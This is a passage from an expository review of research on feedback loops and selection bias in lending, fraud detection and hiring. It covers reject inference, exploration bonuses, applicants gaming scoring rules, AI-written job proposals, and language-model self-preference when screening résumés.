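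Suppose a model checks 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. That labels 4,950 honest applications as fraud, nearly five times the number of real frauds. The next model learns from these labels to flag people who resemble the wrongly flagged applicants.

The experiment ran for four rounds, each a month after the last. The researchers set every model to flag 5% of honest applicants, as measured on the bank's records. Among older applicants, the true share of honest people flagged rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The bank would still have believed that the overall figure was 5%. The difference between age groups tended to grow even when each group had its own cutoff. The paper shows no parallel run with correct labels, so ordinary changes from month to month may account for some of the increase.

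This is worse than the lender's error about band B, which persisted but didn't grow. Here the bank treats its refusals as proof that it was right to refuse, so each round of mistakes adds to the next.

A second experiment in the same paper does assume that fraudsters adapt. Pombal and colleagues added two artificial features that made fraud easy to detect in one group, then made those features useless, as if fraudsters had learned to defeat them. The models that had looked best before the change then caught less fraud and treated the groups less equally, because they had relied on the two features and learned too little from the others. The researchers note that the size of the damage depends on the change they chose to simulate.

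### How much the response rule decides

These studies start with real records, but the records describe people at one time, under the lending policies of that time. Palit and colleagues point out that such records can't show how a population would respond to a different policy. Researchers have to assume a response, and their assumption can reverse the result.

If a default in the 100-person example lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, making 80 loans would raise the group's average by 16.5 points instead of lowering it by 5.25. Equal approval rates would then look beneficial.

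Eutopia can't produce this kind of harm, because borrowers lose nothing when they default. Even if a default took away twice what a repaid loan adds, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation, every loan would help the borrower on average, since the riskiest person repays 75% of the time. Women fall behind because of the application rule. If everyone applied equally often, approving everyone would leave the gap roughly where it started. Palit and colleagues tested part of this dependence by doubling both the boost from each approval and the gain from each repaid loan. In the learned-weight version, the typical gap rose from $252,000 to $1.2 million, though the runs varied widely.

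The simulations' rules also contradict one another. In Eutopia, a person's risk of default stays the same however rich they become. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, one default lowers a borrower's score by as much as two repayments raise it. In the 400-round lending market described earlier, scores rise for people who are likely to repay, whether or not they get a loan.

A simulation can still refute a general claim. Liu and colleagues needed only one plausible rule to show that equal approval rates don't always help the disadvantaged group. To find out whether equal rates would help in a particular market, a lender would have to make loans it normally refuses and record what happens to the borrowers.

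## Field experiments that vary who is accepted and on what terms

Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants first. The borrowers included people Monedo would normally have refused, and it recorded who repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues used these loans to measure how much a lender errs by relying on its ordinary records.

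### Loans made without a credit score

The data cover 59,593 applications from 2013 to 2019. Apart from the unscored loans, Monedo scored all applicants, accepting 39,579 and rejecting 18,047. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. 39% of the loans to people who had passed the scoring went bad, compared with 66% of the unscored loans.

Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of those people would default, the overall default rate of 66% implies that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it normally rejected would default. So Monedo, unlike the lender that refused everyone in band B, was mostly right about the people it turned away, though it could not have learned this from its ordinary records.

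Lenders usually test a new model on accepted applicants whose records they have set aside. Kozodoi and colleagues compared the results of this test with the model's performance on the unscored loans. Among the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the model ranked safest, the true bad rate was about 24%, and the test was typically off by 3.6 percentage points. The model's true chance of ranking a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one was about 80%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and the test was typically off by 12 points.

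Their alternative, Bayesian evaluation, brings the rejected applicants into the test:

1. The analyst combines accepted applicants, whose outcomes are known, with rejected applicants from the same period.
2. An existing model gives each rejected applicant a probability of default.
3. The analyst draws an outcome at random for each of them, using that probability, and measures the new model's performance on everyone.
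4. The analyst repeats the draw many times and averages the results.

This reduced the typical error from 3.6 points to 1.3 on the bad rate, and from 12 points to 1 on the ranking measure.

Bayesian evaluation relies on the old model being roughly right about the people it rejected. Suppose the lender in the two-band example is thinking of lending to everyone. From its own records, all from band A, it would predict that 10% will default. Bayesian evaluation would add band B at the model's mistaken default rate of 40% and predict 22% overall. The true figure is 14%, so the correction makes the forecast worse. Kozodoi and colleagues found in simulations that their method beat the ordinary test even with badly distorted probabilities. But 70% of their simulated applicants were bad risks, so it was fairly safe to assume that rejected people would default.

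### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders can also try to improve the training data through reject inference, which assigns outcomes to rejected applicants so that a model can learn from them too. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) adapted one version, self-learning, for lenders. In self-learning, a model labels some of the rejected applicants, and the analyst then trains on those labels. The later paper refined this method and tested it against eight others on the unscored loans. The table shows some of the results.

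| How the analyst treats rejected applicants | Bad rate among the safest 20–40% |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 23.9% |
| Counts them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Labels them by credit bureau rating | 25.1% |
| Labels them by applying a cutoff to the model's own scores | 24.6% |
| Labels them at random, using an assumed default rate for each range of scores | 24.0% |
| Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 23.5% |
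| Refined self-learning | 22.1% |

Five of the nine methods did worse overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. The worst method counted every rejected applicant as bad. A bank makes the same mistake when it records every blocked application as fraud.

The refined method succeeds by labelling few rejected applicants. It excludes those who look very different from anyone the lender has accepted, because predictions about them are mostly guesswork. A simple model then labels only the applicants whose outcomes it predicts with the most confidence, and it labels more of them as bad risks than as good ones because rejected applicants are riskier on average. The process stops when Bayesian evaluation shows no further improvement. Kozodoi and colleagues found that labelling all rejected applicants removes more of the bias but adds so many wrong labels that the model gets worse.

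The profit estimates are based on an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, in line with statistics on US consumer loans. The refined training method raised the estimated return on money lent by up to 2.07 percentage points. The gain is largest when the lender recovers nothing from bad loans, but the lender then loses money with either model. By the paper's formula, it would lose about 10.7 cents per dollar lent with ordinary training and 8.6 cents with the refined method. If it recovered half of what bad borrowers owed, the refined method would raise its profit from about 3.3 cents per dollar to 4.4.

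Better evaluation was worth more, up to 5.67 points. The lender uses the test to decide what share of applicants to accept, between 10% and 50%, and an over-optimistic test can lead it to accept too many. The gain disappears if bad loans cost almost nothing or almost everything, because the lender would then choose the same extreme, the lowest or highest share, whichever test it used. The exact amounts are doubtful because the paper also reports an extra profit of $29.27 on a $375 loan, but 5.67% of $375 is only about $21.

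### An exploration bonus for résumés

In hiring, an employer can explore at the interview stage. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studies 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and the company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed. The researchers used past applications to simulate whom two algorithms would have chosen, rather than running a live experiment.

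Both algorithms predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. The standard one interviews the people with the highest predictions. The exploring one adds a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B, where B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀV⁻¹(x − x̄)]

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much those features vary in the training data. B is large for people whose features are rare in the data.

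Take a single feature, a philosophy degree, and suppose that 100 of the 2,500 people interviewed so far had one. An applicant with the degree and a predicted chance of 10% gets a bonus of 0.19, for a score of 0.29. An applicant without it and with a predicted chance of 20% gets a bonus of 0.01, for a score of 0.21, so the applicant with the degree gets the interview. After 300 more people with the degree are interviewed, the bonus for having it falls to 0.09. If the predicted chance for the applicant with the degree is still 10%, they now score 0.19 and rank below the other applicant, who scores about 0.22. If the interviews went well, that predicted chance will have risen, and applicants with the degree may still rank higher.

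Li and colleagues trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017. The algorithms then chose among 39,947 later applicants and were retrained after every 100. About 13% of these applicants were Black or Hispanic and 34% were women.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share the company would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
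| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The diversity figures are fairly reliable because the company recorded the demographics of both interviewed and rejected applicants. The hiring rates for applicants selected by the algorithms are harder to establish because the company never interviewed many of them.

Li and colleagues began with applicants who had been interviewed. They ranked these applicants once by the exploring algorithm's score and once by a model of the recruiters' preferences, then compared the top half of each list. The company hired 17% of the applicants who were in the top half only on the algorithm's list, and 6% of those who were in the top half only on the recruiter model's list.

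The estimates in the table extend this to all applicants by weighting interviewees according to their chance of an interview, as with the trial loans in band B. This works only if the recruiters based their choices on information that is also in the data. The assumption is plausible because the recruiters never met the applicants. It could also be tested, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot weak candidates using information missing from the data, the strict ones should have ended up with better interviewees, but they didn't.

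Random assignment also allows a more direct comparison among borderline applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% of those with low scores. The 2.2-point gap could be due to chance, and is far below the 17-point advantage over recruiters in the table. The two figures cover different people, so they don't contradict each other. But the smaller one depends less on modelling assumptions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

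All these results also take the company's hiring decisions as the measure of quality. If its interviewers were biased, the algorithms would learn the bias. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Among them, higher algorithm scores tended to go with better ratings, though the link was not always clear.

The study also does not show that exploration improved hiring through learning. The standard algorithm had the higher estimated hiring rate, and neither algorithm visibly improved over the 16 months. The benefit of learning appeared only in a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily more likely to succeed. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner because the standard one selected so few Black applicants for interviews.

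### Who pays for exploration

About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 unscored loans went bad. Under the profit assumptions above, with half the debt recovered, a lender would lose about 21 cents on each dollar of such loans. Trial loans paid for themselves in the two-band example because most of the rejected applicants there would have repaid, unlike most of Monedo's unscored borrowers.

The experiments can also harm borrowers by leaving them with debts they can't manage and a worse credit record. In the credit-score simulation described earlier, a default takes 150 points off a borrower's score and a repaid loan adds 75. By that rule, Monedo's unscored borrowers would have lost more than 70 points each on average. So an applicant whom a lender accepts as an experiment is not necessarily better off than one it refuses.

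An unsuccessful interview does much less harm, though it takes up the candidate's and the interviewers' time. However, it shows only whether the company would hire the candidate. To learn how doubtful candidates perform in the job, an employer would have to hire some of them, which costs far more.

Interview places are also limited. The exploring algorithm had the same number as the recruiters, so each person it interviewed to learn more took someone else's place. The share of interviewees who were Asian fell from 57% to 43%. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm, the Asian share rose to 63% and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Most applicants were Asian, so when the algorithm had data on race, it treated Asian applicants as familiar and gave them smaller bonuses. Without that data, their less common degrees and work histories counted for more. Black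 and Hispanic applicants still received 14% of the interviews, compared with 9.4% under the recruiters. The features that counted towards the bonus therefore affected which groups lost places to exploration.

The researchers also tried the standard algorithm with a quota that made the mix of interviewees match that of the applicant pool. The estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the algorithm had to pick weak candidates in some batches and pass over strong ones in others.

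### Interest rates set at random

In 2003, a South African lender gave similar customers different interest rates to find out how loan terms affect repayment, which trial loans can't show.

For *Observing Unobservables* (2008), Karlan and Zinman worked with a lender that typically charged about 200% a year. The lender wrote to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate between 3.25% a month and the customer's normal rate, which was at most 11.75% a month. Of these customers, 5,028 applied and 4,348 received loans.

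A high rate may make a loan harder to repay, but it may also put off careful borrowers and attract risky ones. Comparing people who borrowed at high and low rates would mix these two effects. To separate them, the lender gave 41% of approved applicants a lower rate than the letter had offered, and told them only after a loan officer had approved their applications. People who had accepted the same offer then faced different rates. The lender also promised 47% of borrowers their current rate on any further loans for a year, as long as they kept up their payments.

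| Measure of default | Average | Effect of a rate 1 point a month higher | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt overdue | 9% | +0.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | +0.6 points | −2.8 points |
| Accounts in collection | 12% | +0.1 points | −2.5 points |

The promise of a discount on future loans reduced default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure, and larger discounts had larger effects. Borrowers learned of the promise only after everything else about the loan was settled, so it can't have changed who borrowed or on what terms. Whether people repay therefore depends partly on the terms they are offered on future loans.

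The evidence on the current loan's rate is weaker. Only the effect on months in arrears was distinguishable from chance, and only just. The rate may still matter. If the estimate of 0.5 is right, the average discount of 3.5 points a month would reduce overdue debt by about 1.8 points, nearly as much as the promise did. But the results make it unlikely that such a discount changed any of the three measures by more than about 5 points, so these borrowers probably didn't respond as strongly as band B in the earlier example, where a higher rate cut repayment by 20 points.

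It might fit others, because Karlan and Zinman studied people who had already repaid this lender, and first-time borrowers defaulted about twice as often as repeat borrowers. The experiment also only lowered rates, mostly on four-month loans, so a lender that raises rates for people it considers risky could get a different response. They found no clear sign that higher offered rates attracted riskier borrowers, but that problem may be smallest among former customers, because the lender already knows them.

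### Cashiers under biased managers

How employers treat the people they hire also affects the outcomes they record. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, followed 204 new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets over 4,371 working days. A computer set the cashiers' shifts without regard to their preferences, which assigned them to different managers on different days more or less at random. The managers took a test of how readily they associated North African names with words for bad workers. The researchers classed the cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names, about 28% of the total, as minority workers.

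They compared each cashier's performance under more and less biased managers, using the other cashiers to allow for managers who were simply worse at the job. When a manager's bias score was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers:

- were absent about 1 percentage point more often, when the average absence rate was only 1.6%;
- scanned 0.28 fewer items per minute, out of about 18.5;
- took 1.2 seconds longer between customers, or about 4%;
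- worked about 3 minutes less per shift, mainly because they were less likely to stay late.

In a later survey, minority cashiers didn't report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks, and those managers asked them to do less cleaning. Minority cashiers were also slightly less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers in general scanned faster under managers they remembered. Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably had less contact with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort.

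In Coate and Loury's model, an employer's low expectations discourage people from acquiring skills. These cashiers had the same skills from one day to the next, so the managers' bias affected their work directly.

Over all shifts, minority cashiers served about as many customers as their colleagues. With unbiased managers they served about 9% more, although that figure comes from only 301 shifts. Glover and colleagues suggest that the company expected minority applicants to perform less well and held them to a higher standard, so those it hired were better than average. The company's records would then show equal performance without revealing the higher standard.

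A model trained on those records would attribute the managers' effect on performance to the applicants. Hiring more minority cashiers on trial wouldn't correct this, because they would work under the same managers, two-thirds of whom showed moderate to severe bias. The company would have to compare performance under different managers, as the researchers did. The researchers had no data on which cashiers the company kept after their six-month contracts, so they couldn't check whether the lower performance affected later hiring decisions.

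### From one round to a loop

A decision that hides or changes outcomes creates a feedback loop only if the altered data change the next model and that model's decisions alter the data again. A decision can have a strong effect in one round without creating a loop.

Suppose 12% of accounts go to collection in each of two groups of borrowers, and the lender mistakenly believes that one group is safer. It promises cheaper future loans to that group only. If the promise works as it did in South Africa, that group's rate falls to 9.5%, and the next model correctly estimates 9.5% for one group and 12% for the other. If the lender makes the promise to groups with an estimated rate below 10%, the gap will last indefinitely. If its limit is 15%, both groups get the promise in the next round and the gap closes. An experiment that measures the effect of the promise can't show which will happen, because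 that depends on the lender's rule.

People's responses may also change with repetition. The South African borrowers didn't know about the lower rates when they applied. If the lender made such offers every year, customers would come to expect them, and some might apply for that reason. The effect measured when the lower rates were a surprise might then no longer hold.

Li and colleagues retrained their algorithms hundreds of times, but on applications that people had already sent in, so the algorithms' choices could not affect who applied next. The algorithms learned only from those of their chosen applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed, which gave them less data than they would have had in real use.

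Kozodoi and colleagues could follow the whole cycle only in a simulation, with 500 rounds of new applicants who didn't react to the model. The model trained on accepted applicants slowly improved as its records grew, but it never performed as well as a model trained on every applicant's outcome. On average, the bad rate among the applicants it ranked safest was about 6 points higher than among those the other model ranked safest. Refined self-learning recovered about a quarter of that loss. Monedo's single batch of unscored loans can't show whether a real lender's model would improve in the same way.

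## How real applicants respond

Real applicants, unlike those in most models, often have to guess what a selection rule rewards, and many now have software that can write their applications.

### Gaming a published rule

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment on how people game a scoring rule. The researchers put an app on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. Like the apps that Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers, it recorded calls, texts and other phone use. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered weekly cash rewards instead.

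The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour is to change. Through the app, they offered people randomly chosen payments, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for every text they sent that week. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of skill found gaming the system 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

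In other weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner. The rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. People who saw the rule made about 12 more calls than usual and sent about 16 fewer texts. People who knew only the goal made about 7 fewer calls and sent about 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Any of these four changes could be due to chance, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence that people respond to a payment for one behaviour than that they can game a whole rule.

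The researchers also built a rule that accounts for gaming. They assumed that people change each behaviour by an amount equal to its weight in the rule divided by the cost of changing it. By their estimates, a weight of 0.395 cents would lead a typical person to send 11 fewer texts. The new rule lowers the weight to 0.107 cents, which would change the number by only 3. The credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues used a similar formula, but with assumed costs instead of measured ones.

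The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over rules that predicted income, intelligence and phone activity.

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Rule that anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for a high score | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, rule hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward, rule published | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. The rule that anticipated gaming, when published, had an error only 8% higher than that of the secret ordinary rule, so a lender might be able to explain its scoring without losing much accuracy. The experiment may not predict that loss well, though. Phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income, so the income rule had little accuracy to lose. Borrowers who want a loan would also have more at stake than these participants and more time to learn.

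All of this was gaming, since making extra calls doesn't raise a person's income. A week is also too short for most people to start earning more, so the experiment couldn't have detected much improvement.

A lender may be able to estimate the costs of gaming without an experiment of this kind. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and research staff, to predict how participants would respond to the payments. Their answers implied costs that were too low but had a 0.75 correlation with the measured costs.

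### Guessing what an AI assessor wants

When the selection rule isn't published, applicants act on what they believe about the assessor. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. They found that people present themselves as more analytical to an AI because they expect it to value analysis over intuition.

In a pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, researchers advertised two identical jobs for an event planner. One advertisement said that an AI would assess applications, and the other said that a person would. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Those who expected an AI to assess them gave an average rating of 4.41, compared with 4.02 among those who expected a person, but the researchers could not guarantee that they had assigned people to the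 two jobs at random.

Better-controlled studies gave similar results. In one, 1,789 people competed for places in a research pool by ranking eight traits according to how well each described them. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them typically put the four analytical traits a combined two places higher. In another, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks. Their ratings averaged 5.42 out of 7 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI. People adjust their answers for human assessors too, but here they adjusted more than twice as much for an AI.

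These shifts could change who gets selected. Goergen and colleagues calculate that 27% of participants would pass only with an AI assessor if an employer required a score of at least 6. Some of them may have crossed the cutoff simply because people answer differently on different days.

Applicants who change how they describe themselves without changing how they work are gaming the assessment, and this may not help them. The studies didn't test whether real hiring systems reward analytical answers. When the researchers asked participants to consider why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, the shift toward analytical answers disappeared. An employer could therefore change applicants' answers by changing what it tells them about the assessor, without changing the scoring rule.

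### When tailored proposals became cheap

A carefully written application used to take time, which made it useful evidence about the applicant. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how that evidence changed on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In April 2023 the site introduced its own tool, which writes a proposal from the job post with one click, and employers can't see who used it.

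The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal fitted its job as follows:

1. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, compares the proposal with the job post and gives it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions.
2. Five questions concern tailoring, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands the goal. The other four concern general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English.
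3. If the proposal is more than 96% identical to another by the same worker, the five tailoring scores become zero.
4. The tailoring scores count double, and the total is rescaled to run from 0 to 18.

A flawless letter pasted into every application can score at most 5.1. Proposals averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT, and later ones written with the site's tool averaged 11.9. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

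Galdin and Silbert also recorded how long workers took to apply for a job after first clicking on it. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. They compared the period before ChatGPT with the months after 26 March 2024.

| Observed relationship | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
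| Rise in the chance of a five-star completed job for each extra point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None |
| Rise in that chance for each doubling of time spent on the application | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

The first row comes from a statistical model of which workers employers chose, given each worker's price, reputation, country and time of arrival. The fall is steeper per point of score, from about $9 to about $3, because scores became more spread out. Employers adjusted over several months. Three extra points had raised a worker's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%, but this effect began to shrink after ChatGPT appeared and fell to about 10% after the site launched its tool. Employers gave less weight to a feature that had stopped predicting the outcome, as a retrained model would.

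The other two rows suggest why. Workers who spent longer on an application were more likely to do the job well, and tailored text was once a sign that they had spent that time. Time spent still predicts good work, but employers can't observe it. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer had lower scores. Using the tool is therefore gaming in the sense used here, even if a worker only wants to save time.

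Only hired workers have completion records, with 8,185 in the earlier period and 1,659 in the later one. Even with the smaller later sample, a relationship as strong as the earlier one is very unlikely. But this is a comparison over time, not an experiment, and the applicants changed too. After ChatGPT's release, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%.

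AI may also have made ability itself less valuable to employers by helping weaker workers do the job. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) finds some support for this in the records of 49,610 Upwork freelancers up to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the skills, education and reviews on workers' profiles became 7.8% less important for predicting demand in the job categories most exposed to AI, relative to categories with no exposure. Price became 1.1% more important. Siddiq and Zhang had no data on proposals, so they couldn't compare this effect with the effect of writing becoming less informative.

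### What the 19% estimate means

Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often if writing revealed nothing about ability. This figure comes from a model of the market before ChatGPT, not from hiring records after its release.

In the model, each worker knows their own ability and what it would cost them to do the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Effort comes more easily to able workers, so they tend to write better-tailored proposals. Employers use the proposal, the price and the worker's profile to decide whom to hire. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' prices and effort rather than measuring it directly. They estimate that employers would pay about $52 more for a worker one standard deviation higher in ability. Profile information such as reputation and country explains only about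 3% of the differences in ability, so employers have little information about ability beyond the proposal and price.

They then removed the proposals from the model. Workers compete on price, and employers know only the average ability of people with each kind of profile.

| Outcome in the model | Change when proposals disappear |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
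| Hiring of the most able fifth who also have the highest costs | −24% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain from the market | Up by less than 1% |

Able workers lose out partly because their costs tend to be higher, so they struggle to compete on price. Employers hire less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

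The actual change by 2024 may have been smaller. Employers were still willing to pay $14.85 for better-tailored proposals, so writing had not lost all its value to them. They could also interview more people or set trial tasks, which the model leaves out. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. This would be a cheap way to explore, because the employer would see some of the person's work before committing to the whole job.

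### Individual gains and a weaker signal

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that the same tool helped the people who had it. They studied 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on Freelancer.com between January and September 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships had the tool, so the researchers could compare how results changed after its launch for workers with and without it. They measured how well a proposal was tailored to a job post by the overlap in their keywords.

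Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the tool raised the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by 0.43 percentage points, from a base of about 7%. For applications actually written with the tool, the estimated gain was 3.56 points. Both gains are significant only at the 10% level, and the effect of access faded after two months. The estimates for actual hiring are too imprecise to show whether the tool helped. The link between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and a job offer weakened by 79%.

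To see how both can be true, suppose that 50 strong and 50 weak workers apply for similar jobs. At first, 40 of the strong workers and 10 of the weak ones write tailored proposals. Then some of the others start using a tool that tailors proposals for them.

| Who uses the tool | Strong workers among tailored proposals | Strong workers among generic proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
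| Half of those who wrote generic proposals | 45 of 75 (60%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| All of those who wrote generic proposals | 50 of 100 (50%) | – |

When 25 of the 50 applicants without tailored proposals start using the tool to write them, they move from a group in which 20% are strong to one in which 60% are, so their chances improve. But a tailored proposal is now weaker evidence of ability, which hurts the applicants who always wrote their own. Once everyone has a tailored proposal, employers learn nothing about ability from it.

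The measured gain may also largely reflect losses by other applicants. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that workers compete for the same jobs, and they found no change in overall hiring. About 85% of applications came from people with access to the tool. If the total number of contacts stayed the same, a gap of 0.43 points would mean that people with access gained about 0.06 points while the others lost about 0.37.

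Employers also shifted towards evidence that is harder to fake. The link between a worker's review score and being contacted grew by 5%, which could make it harder for newcomers to get their first job. Workers with access to the tool were still more likely to get an offer when they spent longer than usual editing an AI draft.

Better cover letters don't always help the individual applicant. *Labor market signals* (2026), forthcoming in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, describes two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not increase interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. The tool on Freelancer.com changed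 how closely a proposal matched the job, which may be why it had some effect. Both studies concern human readers, but a language model that screens applications may favour machine-written text.

### Who finishes an application

Selection systems can also change which applicants are left to assess. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,296 US applicants for real technology jobs to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. In a recorded interview, applicants answer questions on a website without talking to anyone.

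About 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview, compared with about 68% for a live interview and 40% for a recorded one. The figure for live interviews is rough because that group had only 94 people. Recorded interviews put off many of the most qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one.

The interview format caused this drop, not AI assessment alone, since humans assessed some of the recordings. In a separate experiment with over 600 people, participants thought employers invited more candidates to recorded interviews, which made their own chances seem lower. They also considered the process less fair. The first reason is similar to the one in the model by Horowitz and colleagues, in which people don't apply if their chance of success seems too low to justify the effort.

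An employer that trained a model on these recordings would have no recordings from about 60% of the people it invited. It would still have those people's résumés, so it could at least check how they differed from the people who finished.

*Better Together* (2025) reports an even larger loss, with 75% of applicants dropping out when they had to complete a 30- to 40-minute AI interview to apply. The length of the interview may account for much of this.

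Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real web design job and varied only whether they told applicants that AI or a hiring team would assess them (*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, 2024). When applicants were told it would be AI, women became more likely to complete the application and men less likely, which narrowed the gender gap in completion by 36%. The number and quality of completed applications didn't fall. Follow-up surveys suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from human assessors.

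*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* found the opposite in an online experiment. Participants wrote job applications and decided whether to submit them to a human, a language model or a combination of the two. They applied less often when a language model was involved, and the drop was larger for women. People who disliked competition accounted for the effect. Differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. The other experiment used a real job and ran in late 2021 and early 2022, before most applicants had used a chatbot, while this one used an artificial task and named language models. Employers can't yet assume that announcing AI assessment will attract women or deter them.

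AI interviews can also work well for both sides. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which a firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Applicants assigned to the AI were more likely than those assigned to a human to receive an offer, start work and stay for the first months, although human recruiters still made the hiring decisions. Human interviews also take time and put some people off, so an employer may lose far fewer applicants by replacing a human interviewer with an AI than by adding an AI interview where there was none before.

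## Language models that judge machine-written applications

An employer may screen applications with the same language model that applicants used to write them. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from another source. Researchers have tested for it in hiring in two studies, both laboratory audits in which they ran the models themselves, so neither includes employers' actual decisions.

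### Summaries written by people and by models

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, began with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. They changed only the summary at the top, which was typically about 50 words long:

1. The researchers removed the person's summary and gave the rest of the résumé to a language model, which wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words.
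2. The same model, now acting as the screener, saw the two summaries in random order and picked the stronger candidate. It saw no other part of the résumé and no job advertisement.
3. The researchers repeated this with nine models.

Self-preference here is the difference between how often the screener picked its own summary and how often it picked the person's. A model that picks its own 91% of the time and the person's 9% has a self-preference of 82 percentage points. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points.

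Some of this preference could reflect better writing, so Xu and colleagues used a regression to control for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. A gap of 67 to 82 points remained for the larger models. In a small check with human judges, three of the models still picked their own summaries when the judges thought the human-written ones were better.

The design also gave the models an advantage that the regression may not fully remove. The models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, while people often left details out of theirs. In one published example, the person mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems, and the models' versions add a degree, a second language and high customer satisfaction ratings. A screener that sees only the summaries could reasonably favor the models' versions for these added details.

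Xu and colleagues ran another test in which the models could polish the person's summary but not add or remove facts. By the paper's formula, the gap fell from 82 points to 49 for GPT-4o, but only from 72 to 64 for DeepSeek-V3. Extra facts may therefore explain part of the original result, but not most of it.

It is less clear that the models prefer their *own* text in particular, because the study did not have GPT-4o, for example, compare a DeepSeek summary with a person's. When screeners compared their own summaries with another model's, the results were mixed. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over GPT-4o's by 12 points, GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own by about 18 points, and LLaMA 3.3-70B showed little preference either way. An applicant would probably gain more by using any capable model than by guessing which one the employer uses.

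### The simulated shortlist and two remedies

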